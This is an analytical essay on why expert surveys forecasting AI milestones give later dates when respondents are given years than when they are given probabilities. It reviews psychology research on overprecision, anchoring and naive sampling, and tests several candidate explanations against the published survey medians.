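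The difference persists at high probabilities. The fixed-years half gave a median probability of 90% for 2073, while more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities half gave a 90% date before 2073. This question went to the same respondents as the FAOL question, so the comparison includes far more people than the comparison for any of the 2016 tasks.

Individual answers varied widely, with the middle half of the fixed-years answers for 2043 ranging from 30% to 90%. Adamczewski notes that, because the answers depend so much on framing, purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

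### Do fixed years "universally" give later dates?

AI Impacts wrote that fixed-years framings "universally produce later timelines", but the statement accompanies a chart of occupations, FAOL and HLMI, and doesn't cover the 32 tasks. It holds for every milestone in that chart except truck driver at the 50% mark. In the summary on the same page, AI Impacts claims only that the effect appeared in "most of the tasks and occupations", which fits the task medians better. Grace and colleagues report framing effects in "all our prediction questions" in their 2017 supplement, which could be true even if some of those effects made forecasts earlier.

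AI Impacts' separate page on the effect also describes the fixed-years curves as "consistently a little flatter", which for near-term tasks is often more accurate than calling them delayed. A delay is well supported for HLMI and the more distant occupations, and for the 90% mark on most of the 2016 tasks. For the 50% mark on tasks that researchers expect within about ten years, the direction is much less predictable, and in 2019 the fixed-years framing often gave earlier dates.

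## What psychology has found about the two formats

Psychologists were comparing the two formats by the early 1970s, four decades before the first ESPAI. They mostly asked about quantities that participants didn't know but experimenters could look up, such as the population of a country or the distance between two cities. These quantities aren't dates, so the counterpart of the fixed-years framing is a *fixed-values* format, in which experimenters name a value, say a population of 25 million, and participants give the probability that the true figure is higher. The fixed-probabilities format works as it does in the AI surveys, except that participants answer with a value instead of a number of years.

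Because such questions have known answers, psychologists can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. They have mostly found that participants who supply the values themselves show *overprecision*, meaning their ranges are too narrow for what they know. Participants usually show less of it when they give probabilities for values someone else has chosen.

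### Odds of nine to one and three to one

The best-known comparison is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), where Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with 24 quantities, including the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. One group used the fixed-probabilities format. For each quantity, they gave either a low value that the true value had only a 10% chance of falling below, or a high value that it had only a 10% chance of exceeding. Another group saw the first group's median answer for each quantity and gave the odds that the true value did not lie beyond it.

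If the format made no difference, the median odds should have been 9 to 1, by the same reasoning as for the two halves of the 2016 ESPAI. They were 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

The participants who supplied values were clearly overconfident. Outcomes they had defined as 10% likely happened 24% of the time. Those who supplied odds gave such outcomes an average probability of 34%, and 26% happened. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that this group was too conservative, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 34% and 26% amounts to about two of the 24 quantities. The conclusion also depends on which average is used, because the median odds of 3 to 1 imply a 25% chance, which is almost exactly right. The difference between 9 to 1 and 3 to 1 is better evidence of a format effect, since it doesn't depend on how the 24 quantities turned out.

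They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a salient value and adjust too little. In another demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

On this account, a person who has to name a high value for the distance to Beijing starts from their best guess, say 3,500 kilometers, and moves upward. They stop too soon, and do the same when moving down to a low value, so the range between the two is too narrow. A person who has to judge whether the distance exceeds a given figure, say 5,000 kilometers, doesn't need to start from a best guess. They might start from even odds and move too little toward certainty. Or they might start from the 5,000 kilometers in the question, which would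 make distances around that figure seem more plausible. Either way, their odds end up closer to even, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two starting points.

Other early results fit the account less well. Pitz (1974) gave 38 people statements such as "the population of Brazil exceeds 85 million" and asked for the probability that each was true. Their answers were overconfident, although anchoring on even odds should have made them too cautious. Pitz had chosen difficult items, and people judging whether given statements are true tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Whether the fixed-values format makes people cautious therefore depends on how hard the questions are.

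Selvidge (1975) varied the order of the questions within the fixed-probabilities format. The truth fell outside the extremes 8% of the time when participants gave the middle of their distribution first, and 16% of the time when they gave the extremes first. If people anchor on a best guess and set the extremes too close to it, stating the middle first should presumably have increased the error rate. A defender of anchoring could reply that people think of a best guess in either case, but anchoring doesn't explain why stating it first helped.

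### How often the truth surprises people

Psychologists often measure overprecision by counting surprises, cases where the truth falls outside the range between a person's 1% and 99% points. A well-calibrated person is surprised 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the figure was about 30%. Rewards for good calibration did not eliminate the problem, and sophisticated participants had it too. Alpert and Raiffa worked mainly with Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. They gave two groups detailed feedback and urged them to spread their extreme values further apart, and the groups' surprises fell from 39% to 23%.

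A lack of information isn't enough to explain such results. Brown (1973) asked 31 people about 14 quantities and supplied extensive historical data with each. For a question about the consumer price index in December 1970, for example, participants saw the index's value for every quarter from early 1962 to mid-1970. Their surprise rate was still 42%. On 11 of the 14 questions, copying down the historical minimum and maximum would have produced no surprises.

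Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards tested how much of this comes from the format. They reported the experiment in 1975 and published it in a journal in 1978 as *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions on Continuous Variables*. Five groups, each with seven to nine students, answered questions about 20 quantities. Two groups supplied values for probabilities of 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99%, which one group saw as probabilities and the other as odds. The other three groups were given five values for each quantity, such as a Canadian population of 25 million, and said how likely the true figure was to exceed each one. One of these groups answered in probabilities, another in odds, and the third by marking odds on a logarithmic scale.

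| What the students supplied | Truth inside the middle 50% range | Truth outside the 1%–99% range |
|---|---|---|
| Values for given probabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Values for given odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities for given values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds for given values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds on a logarithmic scale for given values | 31% | 20% |
| *Perfect calibration* | *50%* | *2%* |

The formats differ mainly in the tails. In the middle of the distribution, neither is consistently better, and the students who supplied ordinary probabilities gave middle ranges that were slightly too wide. But their surprise rate was 5%, compared with 34% for the students who supplied values. Students who answered on the logarithmic scale had a surprise rate of 20%, so giving people the values and asking for probabilities isn't enough for good calibration. It also matters whether people can work comfortably with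 the scale.

This result calls for caution because the groups were small and because the values in a question can give away information. Someone with no idea of Canada's population learns from the question that 25 million is a figure worth asking about, and the five values together outline a plausible range. If the experimenters choose these values with the right answer in mind, some of the improvement in calibration comes from the values themselves. The years in an AI survey can't help respondents in this way, because the people who choose them don't know the answer either.

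Weather forecasters are the main exception to the pattern. Murphy and Winkler ran two experiments in which forecasters predicted the next day's high temperature. Five used the fixed-probabilities format, and four gave probabilities for temperature ranges of a fixed width. The first group was better calibrated. The temperature fell inside their middle 50% range 45% of the time in one experiment and 54% in the other. It fell outside their 12.5%–87.5% range 27% and 21% of the time, compared with 25% under perfect calibration.

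Nine forecasters are too few to overturn the other results, and Pitz found the usual pattern when 44 students used both formats. But the forecasters do show that people can supply the values without being overprecise. They make forecasts of this kind as part of their job and learn the outcome the next day, which may explain their success. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Staël von Holstein (1971) had 28 participants forecast temperature and rainfall by giving probabilities for fixed ranges, and they did badly, with a quarter of the outcomes falling below the point that should have had only 7% below it.

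### Producing a range and judging one

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) used the term *format dependence* for the way the same beliefs can look well or badly calibrated depending on how the researcher asks about them. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) summarizes this research. People show almost no overconfidence on average when they choose between two answers and state their confidence, and a little when they give the probability that a single statement is true. They show a great deal when they produce ranges. When asked for ranges that are 100% certain to contain the truth, people often give ranges that contain it only about 40% of the time.

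Hansson and colleagues set out to fix a flaw in the comparison. A statement such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants" concerns one side of a person's distribution, but a range has two ends, and the truth can fall beyond either. The difference in calibration might have come from this rather than from whether people supplied values or probabilities. The researchers therefore had two groups of 20 students work with the same ranges.

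The producers each gave population ranges for 120 randomly chosen countries. They were asked to be 50% certain that the range contained the true population for 40 of the countries, 75% certain for another 40 and 100% certain for the rest. Each judge then estimated the probability that each of one producer's ranges contained the true population. The judges were much less overconfident than the producers (p = 0.004). When the judges later produced their own ranges for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the producers had been. The judges were therefore calibrated differently in the two formats, a within-person difference that the ESPAI's design can't show.

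Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective probability intervals*, ran two more experiments of this kind and reported that overconfidence was "almost abolished" when participants judged ranges instead of producing them. They also used this finding to develop a method for reducing overconfidence. A person states how probable it is that a range contains the truth, and the range is widened or narrowed until the person gives it the desired probability. This produces a range for a fixed probability, as in the fixed-probabilities format, but the person only judges probabilities. The method improved calibration, which suggests that the overconfidence comes from having to produce values.

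### The naive sampling model

The same researchers proposed an explanation that involves no faulty adjustment. According to their *naive sampling model*, people accurately report what they remember, but they treat a handful of remembered examples as though it were the whole population. For a question about Burma, the steps are:

1. The person recalls a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia, and this defines a reference class of other Asian countries.
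2. They recall the populations of a few members of the class, for example 5, 20, 50 and 130 million.
3. They read the answer directly off these examples. Asked for a range that is certain to contain Burma's population, they say 5 to 130 million. Asked how likely it is to lie between 15 and 60 million, they note that two of the four examples do and say 50%.

The answer about probability is roughly unbiased. A person who recalls only four countries might be far off in a particular case, but the proportion of examples inside a given range is right on average. The range is biased, and a short calculation shows by how much. If Burma is a typical member of its class, it is effectively a fifth draw from the same pool as the four remembered countries. Each of the five is equally likely to have the smallest population, and likewise the largest, so there is a two-in-five chance that Burma lies outside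 the range of the other four. For $n$ remembered examples,

$$P(\text{truth inside the range}) = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With three examples, a supposedly certain range contains the truth only 50% of the time, which agrees with a simulation that Hansson and colleagues ran on the populations of 188 countries. The figure rises to 75% with seven examples and to 90% with 19.

Narrower ranges also contain the true value less often than they should, for two reasons. Small samples tend to be less spread out than the population they come from, and they are also centered in the wrong place. Hansson and colleagues calculate that, with four examples, the first problem reduces the share of true values inside a 50% range to 39%, and both together reduce it to 34%. Someone who knew some statistics could correct for both by widening the range. The model assumes that people don't do this,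 and "naive" refers to that assumption.

Judging a range also involves a small bias, because the person can't recall Burma's own population but may well recall that of a country that set one end of the range. Suppose the continent has 45 other countries, and producers and judges each recall three at random. The judges would then give the supposedly certain ranges an average probability of about 53%, while 50% of the ranges would contain the true value.

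The judges in the experiment were more overconfident than that, by about 10 percentage points on average. Hansson and colleagues suggest that producers and judges tend to remember the same countries, which is plausible, since nearly everyone asked about Asia will think of China. If a judge recalled exactly the same examples as the producer, the two would agree about the range and the format effect would disappear. This explanation reconciles the model with the result but makes it harder to test, because the right amount of overlap could explain an effect of almost any size.

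So people who judge their own ranges shouldn't lose much confidence in them if they remember the same examples. Pitz had collected a little evidence on this from six people. He asked them to divide their distributions into three equally likely parts and, a few days later, to choose among bets based on their own answers. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle part, although such middle parts usually contained the truth less than a third of the time. With so few people, the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that format effects depend partly on whether the value in a question comes from the person answering or from someone else.

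Anchoring and naive sampling both predict overprecision when people supply the values, but they differ on the effect of knowledge. Under naive sampling, people who can recall more examples should produce better ranges, whereas anchoring gives no obvious reason to expect this. In another of Pitz's experiments, the middle third of people's distributions contained the truth 23% of the time for national populations, 27% for the heights of famous buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. Pitz had expected participants to know least about the populations and most about the ages. Naive sampling predicts this order but doesn't explain the 47%, because recalling more examples should only bring the figure up to the one-third that perfect calibration would give.

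In the fixed-values format, anchoring on even odds should also make answers too cautious, while naive sampling should leave them close to calibrated. The results fit naive sampling somewhat better, since Tversky and Kahneman's participants were only slightly too cautious and the people who judged population ranges were slightly too confident. None of these experiments rules out the possibility that both mechanisms operate together.

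### Later comparisons

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, compared the two formats using a tool of decision analysts, the probability wheel. The wheel is a disc with a colored sector, and the sector's size sets the chance that a spin will land on it. In the fixed-probabilities version, the sector stays the same, and the participant compares a bet on the wheel with bets on different values of the quantity. When the two bets seem equally attractive, the participant is taken to give that value the same probability as the sector. In the fixed-values version, the value stays the same and the comparisons establish its probability.

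They found a "slight but consistent" advantage for fixed values. Participants' cumulative probabilities more often rose as they should, and the resulting estimates were more accurate and more precise. The fixed-values version was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

The surprise rates in the 1975 experiment differed by a factor of seven, but the difference here was "slight", possibly because participants in both versions made a series of choices between bets. Nobody had to come up with an extreme value unaided, the step where anchoring and naive sampling would cause the largest errors. If so, the large differences in other experiments come partly from asking people to write down a number, as the AI surveys also do.

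Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, extended the fixed-values idea by dividing the entire range of possible values into intervals and asking participants for the probability that each interval contains the truth. In three experiments, this significantly reduced overprecision compared with asking for a range directly. Haran notes in his dissertation that 90% ranges typically contain the right answer about half of the time, and he reports that the new method sometimes eliminated overprecision.

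Part of this improvement may have little to do with whether people are asked for values or probabilities. Haran and colleagues credit the method's success to making people consider every possible outcome, including those they would otherwise have ignored. With an ordinary fixed-values question, a person who gives a 30% chance of HLMI within 40 years implicitly puts 70% on later dates or never, but doesn't have to think about those outcomes.

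Giving people a set of intervals creates a different problem, *partition dependence*, in which they spread their probability too evenly over the intervals the researcher chose. If an experimenter splits one interval into two, the two parts tend to receive more probability in total than the whole did. So the fixed-values format can improve calibration while making the answers sensitive to an arbitrary choice of values, and badly chosen values could presumably make calibration worse.

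Researchers may not be able to avoid the choice of format by correcting the answers afterwards, for example by doubling the width of every range. In a comment that appears in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, the psychologist Jon Baron describes overprecision as a psychological problem that no mathematical fix will solve consistently, though some changes to how people make the judgment might help a lot. Baron says he doesn't know the literature very well, but the experiments are consistent with his view. Overprecision varies widely between tasks, from almost none among some weather forecasters to dozens of percentage points among students, so a correction that suits one group would badly distort the answers of another.

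### A wider distribution is not a later one

These experiments are about the width of people's distributions, whereas the result from the AI surveys is mostly about their position. Suppose a person expects a temperature of about 20°C tomorrow. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give a 10% chance that it will be below 16°C, a 50% chance that it will be below 20°C and a 90% chance that it will be below 24°C. If the fixed-values format makes their distribution wider by half, the same three points become 14°C, 20°C and 26°C. The midpoint is still 20°C, so the person isn't predicting warmer weather.

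The equivalent change for a date would bring the 10% date closer, push the 90% date further away and leave the 50% date where it was. Some of the nearer AI milestones show this flatter curve. The curve for HLMI is later at both the 10% and 50% marks, so a difference in width can't explain it without a further assumption.

This distinction also explains how two statements about the literature that seem to conflict can both be true. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that forecasting researchers had already documented differences between the framings, but psychologists had mainly documented differences in the width and calibration of forecasts. AI Impacts was describing a shift toward later dates in the fixed-years framing when it wrote, "We have not seen this bias elsewhere."

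Grace and colleagues cite two works for their statement. An article by Wallsten, Shlomi, Nataf and Tomlinson (2016) in the journal *Decision* covers efficient ways to encode people's probability distributions for numerical quantities. A conference paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore, whose reference lists both 2013 and November 2016 as the date, covers probability forecasts of continuous quantities. Neither topic is specific to dates, and an effect of format on quantities in general would not necessarily make forecast dates later.

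A similar shift may also exist elsewhere, hidden by the usual measures. A surprise rate counts all the true values that fall outside a person's range, whether above or below it. If naming the values led people to guess systematically higher, more true values would fall below their ranges and fewer above, and the total might barely change. Tversky and Kahneman likewise pooled low and high values when they reported odds of 3 to 1. To detect a shift, researchers would have to compare the middle of the distribution in each format, for many quantities of the same kind. They have little reason to look for one in temperatures or populations, because no theory predicts that the fixed-values format would raise estimates of, for example, a country's population.

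Grace and colleagues added that there was "no clear guidance" on which framing leads to more accurate predictions. That understates the evidence on the width of people's probability distributions. By 2017, experiments over four decades had found that people who write down values for given probabilities tend to produce distributions that are too narrow, and most direct comparisons had found better calibration when the researcher names the values. It was still unclear how large the advantage is, why it arises and whether it holds for experienced forecasters. The experiments give almost no guidance on the position of the distribution, which matters most for a question about when something will happen.

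The closest work in this literature to the AI surveys is *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a University of Maryland dissertation that Wallsten co-supervised. It studies forecasts of when events will happen, but it compares ways of choosing the dates in a fixed-years question and doesn't settle whether to name years or probabilities. Individual forecasters were more accurate when everyone was given the same dates than when the dates were random, but a group's combined forecast was more accurate with random dates, perhaps because the errors due to any particular set of dates then partly cancel out.

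The dissertation warns that for events that happen long after the last date in the question, the forecast depends heavily on the researcher's fitted curve and may reflect little of what the forecasters believed.

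## Why naming the year yields later dates

No study has established what causes the gap. Zhang and colleagues left the question to future research, and Grace and colleagues report the 2023 result without explaining it. Five explanations are plausible. Each predicts where the gap should be large and which format should give later dates, so each can be checked against the published medians.

The right explanation, or combination of explanations, has to account for why naming the year produces later curves for HLMI and other distant milestones, and flatter curves for nearer tasks. It also has to account for the 2019 survey, where naming year 10 led to earlier forecasts for several tasks.

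The 2023 HLMI answers are the best test case. If we join the fixed-probabilities medians (5, 20 and 50 years) with straight lines, we can read off the chance that this half of the respondents would presumably have given for each year the other half was asked about.

| Year | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities half | Median answer in the fixed-years half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
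| 40 | 77% | 50% |

### A pull toward even odds

People who have to give a probability might start from even odds and adjust too little, which is one way to apply Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring account to the fixed-years framing. If $p$ is the chance a person would otherwise give and $w$ is the strength of the pull, the answer is

$$\text{answer} = (1-w)\,p + w \times 50\%$$

This shrinks high probabilities, raises low ones and leaves 50% alone.

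With $w = 0.375$, the formula fits the 2016 truck-driver answers for years 10 and 20. Both halves gave 50% for year 10, but for year 20 the fixed-years half gave 75% and the other half gave 90%. A pull that strong would keep every fixed-years answer below about 81%, yet that half gave truck driving a 95% chance by year 50, and many of the narrow tasks had medians of 99% for that year. So the pull must weaken when people feel nearly certain.

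The narrow tasks show a similar mix. For the nine tasks that the fixed-probabilities half expected to be 90% likely within 10 years, the fixed-years half's medians for year 10 were mostly between 50% and 70%, as a pull toward 50% predicts. Two were 40%, which such a pull can't explain, but with groups this small those two could easily be noise. The 2019 answers also include some low probabilities that look too high. For example, the fixed-years half gave a 40% chance of AI writing simple Python code by year 5, while the fixed-probabilities half gave only 10%.

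For HLMI, the explanation fails. It predicts an answer above 23% for year 10, but the median was 10%. For year 20 it predicts exactly 50%, however strong the pull, but the median was 30%. The answer for year 40 was below 77%, as the explanation predicts, but a drop to 50% would require $w = 1$, meaning that respondents ignored their own beliefs completely. The explanation fails even more clearly for the job of AI researcher, where it predicts a fixed-years answer of 50% for year 50 and the actual answer was 10%.

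Anchoring on the named year instead of on even odds doesn't explain the later dates. Suppose a person's best guess for HLMI is 20 years. Asked about year 10, they start from 10 and move too little toward 20, so their guess comes out too early and they give year 10 a higher probability. Asked about year 40, they guess too late and give a lower probability. Both answers again move toward 50%, and the answer doesn't change if the named year is the person's best guess.

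### Dates that start from the present

The distortion might instead be in the fixed-probabilities half, where respondents have to give a number of years. A natural way is to start from now and count forward until the date seems late enough. If people stop too soon, their dates will be too early.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2009), in *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, found evidence of this kind of error. They asked people to estimate when something would happen, either as a number of units ("How many days until...") or as an end point ("On what date..."). When the length of the interval was uncertain, estimates in units were consistently lower than those given as end points. People who counted in larger units gave higher estimates, as one would expect if they were adjusting step by step and stopping too soon. Warning people about insufficient adjustment reduced the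 effect.

The "how many years" wording in AI Impacts' questionnaire is close to LeBoeuf and Shafir's unit-based question. They found that people who generate a number of units tend to underestimate, and only the fixed-probabilities half has to generate one. But neither of their questions asked for a probability, so their result doesn't show that a fixed-years question would avoid the error.

Suppose that people adjust only part of the way, so that all of their dates are too early by the same proportion. Multiplying the fixed-probabilities dates by a single factor should then reproduce the fixed-years answers. For HLMI in 2023, a factor of 2 turns 5, 20 and 50 years into 10, 40 and 100. The stretched curve gives a 10% chance by year 10, 23% by year 20 and 50% by year 40. The actual fixed-years answers were 10%, 30% and 50%.

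The table applies the same method to other milestones. The factor for HLMI in 2016 comes from Grace and colleagues' regression, and the others are chosen to match the fixed-years answer for the last named year.

| Milestone | Stretch factor | Predicted fixed-years answers | Actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 | 2 | 10%, 23%, 50% | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| HLMI, 2016 | 1.4 | 5%, 10%, 32% | 1%, 10%, 30% |
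| Surgeon, 2016 | 1.7 | 6%, 14%, 50% | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher, 2016 | 2 | 2%, 4%, 10% | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| FAOL, 2023 | 1.25 | 2%, 4%, 10% | 0%, 2%, 10% |

The model fits well for one so simple, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each row has its own factor, chosen to match one answer, so only two answers are left to test the model. For AI researcher and FAOL, those two answers are so close to zero that almost any late curve would fit them. The HLMI and surgeon rows are better tests.

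This explanation fits near-term tasks poorly. In the forecasts for truck drivers, the 50% date was the same in both halves, but the 90% date was about twice as far away in the fixed-years half, so no single factor accounts for both. The 2019 reversals fit even less well. If dates in the fixed-probabilities half come out too early, the fixed-years half should give later dates, but in the reversals it gave earlier ones.

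Some evidence also casts doubt on the mechanism. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, December 2025) reports four studies with 898 participants. If people adjust from an anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. The studies did not confirm this, and Röseler and colleagues propose discarding the current version of the model. They also cite an earlier replication attempt in which forewarning people made no difference to anchoring, unlike the warning in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study.

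These results bear only indirectly on the AI surveys. The participants considered a more or less random number supplied by the experimenter, whereas people answering a "how many years" question supply their own starting point, the present. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledged that nobody can observe the adjustment directly. Their finding that people give lower estimates in units than in dates could also hold even if the explanation for it changes.

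A direct test would be to ask half of a fixed-probabilities group "in what year" instead of "how many years". Müller and Bostrom did ask for a year, but they used an easier definition of HLMI, so a comparison with the ESPAI can't isolate the wording. Existing data might allow a rougher test, because some fixed-probabilities respondents in 2023 wrote a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years such as 10, and Grace and colleagues converted those answers. If these people were thinking in dates, their forecasts should be later than others' in the same half. But they weren't randomly chosen, so a difference could have other causes.

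### A question that assumes the event will happen

Fixed-years respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive can write 0% or another low number. Doubters in the fixed-probabilities half get a box labeled "years", even for the 90% probability, for which they may have no date to give.

Few people seem to have answered "never" in the 2023 ESPAI. The analysts counted each such answer as 100 million years, so the average answer shows roughly how many there were. Adamczewski reports an average of about 457,000 years for a 90% chance of HLMI, which implies about four answers of "never" among the 875 people in that half, or 0.5%. For a 50% chance the average was 1,310 years, so nobody can have answered "never", because a single such answer would have raised the average by more than 100,000 years. By contrast, 16.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked the "never" box for a 90% chance, even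 though their version of HLMI was easier to achieve. They surveyed a different group a decade earlier, but a thirtyfold difference suggests that some doubters in the ESPAI gave a date because they were asked for one.

Others may have left the question blank. Grace and colleagues report that respondents answered the average question 96% of the time. They most often skipped the fixed-probabilities question about AI researchers, which 90.3% answered. The team also dropped 568 incomplete answers across all milestones. If a person gave dates for 10% and 50% but left the 90% line empty, the team would have dropped the entire answer. If doubters are more likely to do this, the fixed-probabilities half loses some of its latest forecasts.

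But a median is hard to move this way. If, generously, a tenth of the people in the fixed-probabilities half gave no usable answer for HLMI, and all of them would have put the 50% date later than the median, including them would move the median up to what is now the 56th percentile. With the median at 20 years and the 85th percentile at 50, that is roughly 25 years, well short of the 40 years in the other half. Doubters who wrote a distant date instead of "never" don't affect the median.

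A broader version of the explanation applies to everyone. Respondents might take the question to mean "assuming HLMI happens, when?" If $q$ is the chance that it ever happens, their answers describe the curve

$$F_{\text{assumed}}(t) = \frac{F(t)}{q}$$

which is higher than $F(t)$ at every date. Turning the 30% for year 20 into 50% requires $q = 0.6$, so the typical researcher would have to believe there is a 40% chance that HLMI never arrives. Few seem to be so doubtful. Since 83.5% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did not tick "never" for the 90% line, they presumably gave HLMI at least a 90% chance of arriving eventually. With $q = 0.9$, the fixed-years half should have given 45% for year 20.

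The same formula would apply if fixed-years respondents started from 0%, because HLMI doesn't exist today, and moved up too little. This explanation would work even if nobody believed that HLMI may never come, but it requires a roughly constant ratio between the two halves' probabilities. For HLMI in 2023, the ratio rose from 0.43 at year 10 to 0.65 at year 40. For truck drivers, it was 1 at year 10 and 0.83 at year 20.

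Extreme skeptics about FAOL seem to be about as common in both halves of the survey. In 2023, at least 15% of the fixed-years half gave FAOL a 0% chance even by year 50. At least 15% of the fixed-probabilities half said FAOL would take 100 years or more to reach a 10% chance, and they could reasonably have rounded their chance for year 50 down to zero. The many zeros are therefore weaker evidence than they look that doubters answer differently when the survey names the year.

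### Reading the question as three separate periods

Some fixed-years respondents may give the chance for each period separately instead of the cumulative chance, leaving out everything before that period.

In an invented example, a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance by year 10, 30% by year 20 and 65% by year 40. The chances for the separate periods are 10% for the first ten years, 20% for the next ten and 35% for the twenty after that. If the researcher writes down 10%, 20% and 35%, the analysts will treat these numbers as cumulative. The researcher's real 50% date is about 31 years away, but the analysts' curve reaches only 35% by year 40. Extending it in a straight line puts the 50% date 60 years away.

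Some people clearly misunderstood the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed falling probabilities from 206 participants, and 67 participants gave answers that added up to 100%. (A later passage in the same appendix gives these counts as 196 and 7, so the exact numbers are uncertain.) If nearly all of the 206 were in the fixed-years half, they made up about 15% of it. In 2022, the team removed falling probabilities from 38 of 711 respondents, or 5%, across both halves.

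This filter catches a misread answer only when its numbers fall from one period to the next. That happens when a person expects the event soon and gives, for instance, a 60% chance for the first ten years, 25% for the next ten and 10% after that. For a distant milestone, the later periods are longer and more likely to contain the event, so the separate chances rise, as in the invented example, and the answer looks like a valid cumulative one. Misread answers should therefore pass the filter most often for distant milestones, which is also where the fixed-years curve is latest.

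The rule about answers adding up to 100% doesn't solve this problem, because someone who divides 100% into 20%, 30% and 50% stays in the data unless they gave falling probabilities for another milestone. The team couldn't delete every such answer, because 10%, 30% and 60% also add up to 100% and may be a sensible cumulative forecast.

The filter probably left in many answers even from the people it caught. Respondents gave about 6.5 answers each, so these 206 people would have given about 1,300, of which the team removed 672. If they misread every question, the remaining half of their answers, about 8% of the fixed-years data, were misread too. Correcting that 8% would raise the HLMI median for year 20 from 30% to at most roughly 40%, which is now the 58th percentile. This limit assumes that all of the misread answers came from people who would otherwise have been above the median. People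 who misread every question without ever giving falling numbers would add to it.

Year 10 is a cleaner test of this explanation. The first period starts now, so its separate and cumulative probabilities are the same, and a person who misreads the question still gives the right answer for it. Under this explanation, there should be no gap at year 10, but the HLMI forecasts already had one, as did the forecasts for most of the near-term tasks at the 90% mark.

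The forecasts for truck drivers fit the misreading explanation better, because they show no gap at year 10 and a clear one at year 20. Misreading may well add to the gap at the later named years, but something else must cause the gap where it appears at the first.

### Long windows, lists of years and favorite numbers

Fixed-years respondents might also give too little weight to how far away the named year is. If 40 years feels much like 20 to them, they will report similar probabilities for both, and the curve will be too flat.

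Psychologists have found that distant stretches of time feel compressed. Kim and Zauberman (2009) measured diminishing sensitivity in each person's sense of future time and found that its strength predicted how that person discounted delayed rewards. In an experiment in *Thinking about time*, how long a month felt to participants depended on how far in the future it was, even after the researchers controlled for how busy people expected to be. However, these studies are about how long a period feels, not the chance of something happening within it.

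Compressed time also doesn't produce a gap by itself. If a person feels that year 40 is closer than it is, this should affect the chance they give for year 40 and the year they give for a 50% chance in the same way, so both answers would still lie on one curve. A gap requires some difference between the formats. For example, people might attend closely to time when they have to name a year and less closely when the survey gives them one.

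Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in temporal discounting*, describe a well-replicated finding that people discount a future reward less when they see its date (August 31) than when they see the delay (25 days). Both ESPAI framings use delays, "in 20 years" in one and "how many years" in the other, so this effect can't explain why their forecasts differ.

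The medians give little sign that respondents neglected the length of the window, although the fixed-years curves are flatter than the other half's. A constant yearly chance that gives 50% within 10 years gives 75% within 20 and 97% within 50. The fixed-years answers for truck drivers were 50%, 75% and 95%. In AI Impacts' results for the 32 narrow tasks, nine had a fixed-years median of exactly 50% for year 10, and the middle value of their year-20 medians was also 75%. For HLMI in 2023, the answers rose faster than a constant yearly chance would imply. A constant chance that gives 10% by year 10 gives 19% by year 20 and 34% by year 40, while respondents gave 30% and 50%.

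There is better evidence that people respond to a year's place in the list, where year 10 moved from first in 2016 to last in 2019. Four of the tasks for which the 2019 fixed-probabilities half gave a 50% date of 10 years were also in the 2016 survey:

| Task | Fixed probabilities: years until 50%, in 2016 and 2019 | Fixed years: chance by year 10, in 2016 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a history essay | 7, then 10 | 25%, then 85% |
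| Recognizing an object from one image | 8, then 10 | 25%, then 60% |
| Folding laundry | 5.5, then 10 | 55%, then 80% |
| Writing simple Python code | 10, then 10 | 50%, then 70% |

A change of opinion is an unlikely explanation, because the fixed-probabilities dates stayed the same or moved later while the fixed-years forecasts became much more optimistic. The 2019 wording, "achieved and made public", was also harder to satisfy. The simplest explanation is that respondents tend to spread out their three answers, giving a low probability for the nearest year and a high one for the furthest. This resembles partition dependence, with a list of years instead of intervals. The effect is uncertain because the groups were small and nobody randomized the list of years, but it would explain why the usual gap reversed in 2019.

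A year's position in the list doesn't explain the HLMI result. Year 40 came last, which should have raised the probability respondents gave, but that probability was still far below what the other half's answers implied. If the list affects HLMI answers the way it seems to affect task answers, the gap would be even larger without it.

The last possible explanation is that respondents favor certain numbers. Some may write 50% to mean "I have no idea" rather than "as likely as not". In 2016, nine task medians for year 10 were exactly 50%, while only three were 40% and one was 60%, which hints that respondents favor 50%. But medians tend to land on round numbers anyway, so direct evidence would require individual answers.

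The other half also has a favorite number, 10 years. Rounding to 10 can make a date earlier or later, so it doesn't obviously bias the answers in either direction. A preference for 50% also can't explain the median of 30% for HLMI by year 20. Favorite numbers are more likely to hide small gaps than to create large ones.

### Which explanations can work together

These explanations can all be true at once. Anchoring on the present and assuming the event will happen affect people who supply dates, while a pull toward even odds, misreading and the list of years affect people who supply probabilities. The measured gap is the difference between the two groups' forecasts, so distortions in both can add up or cancel out.

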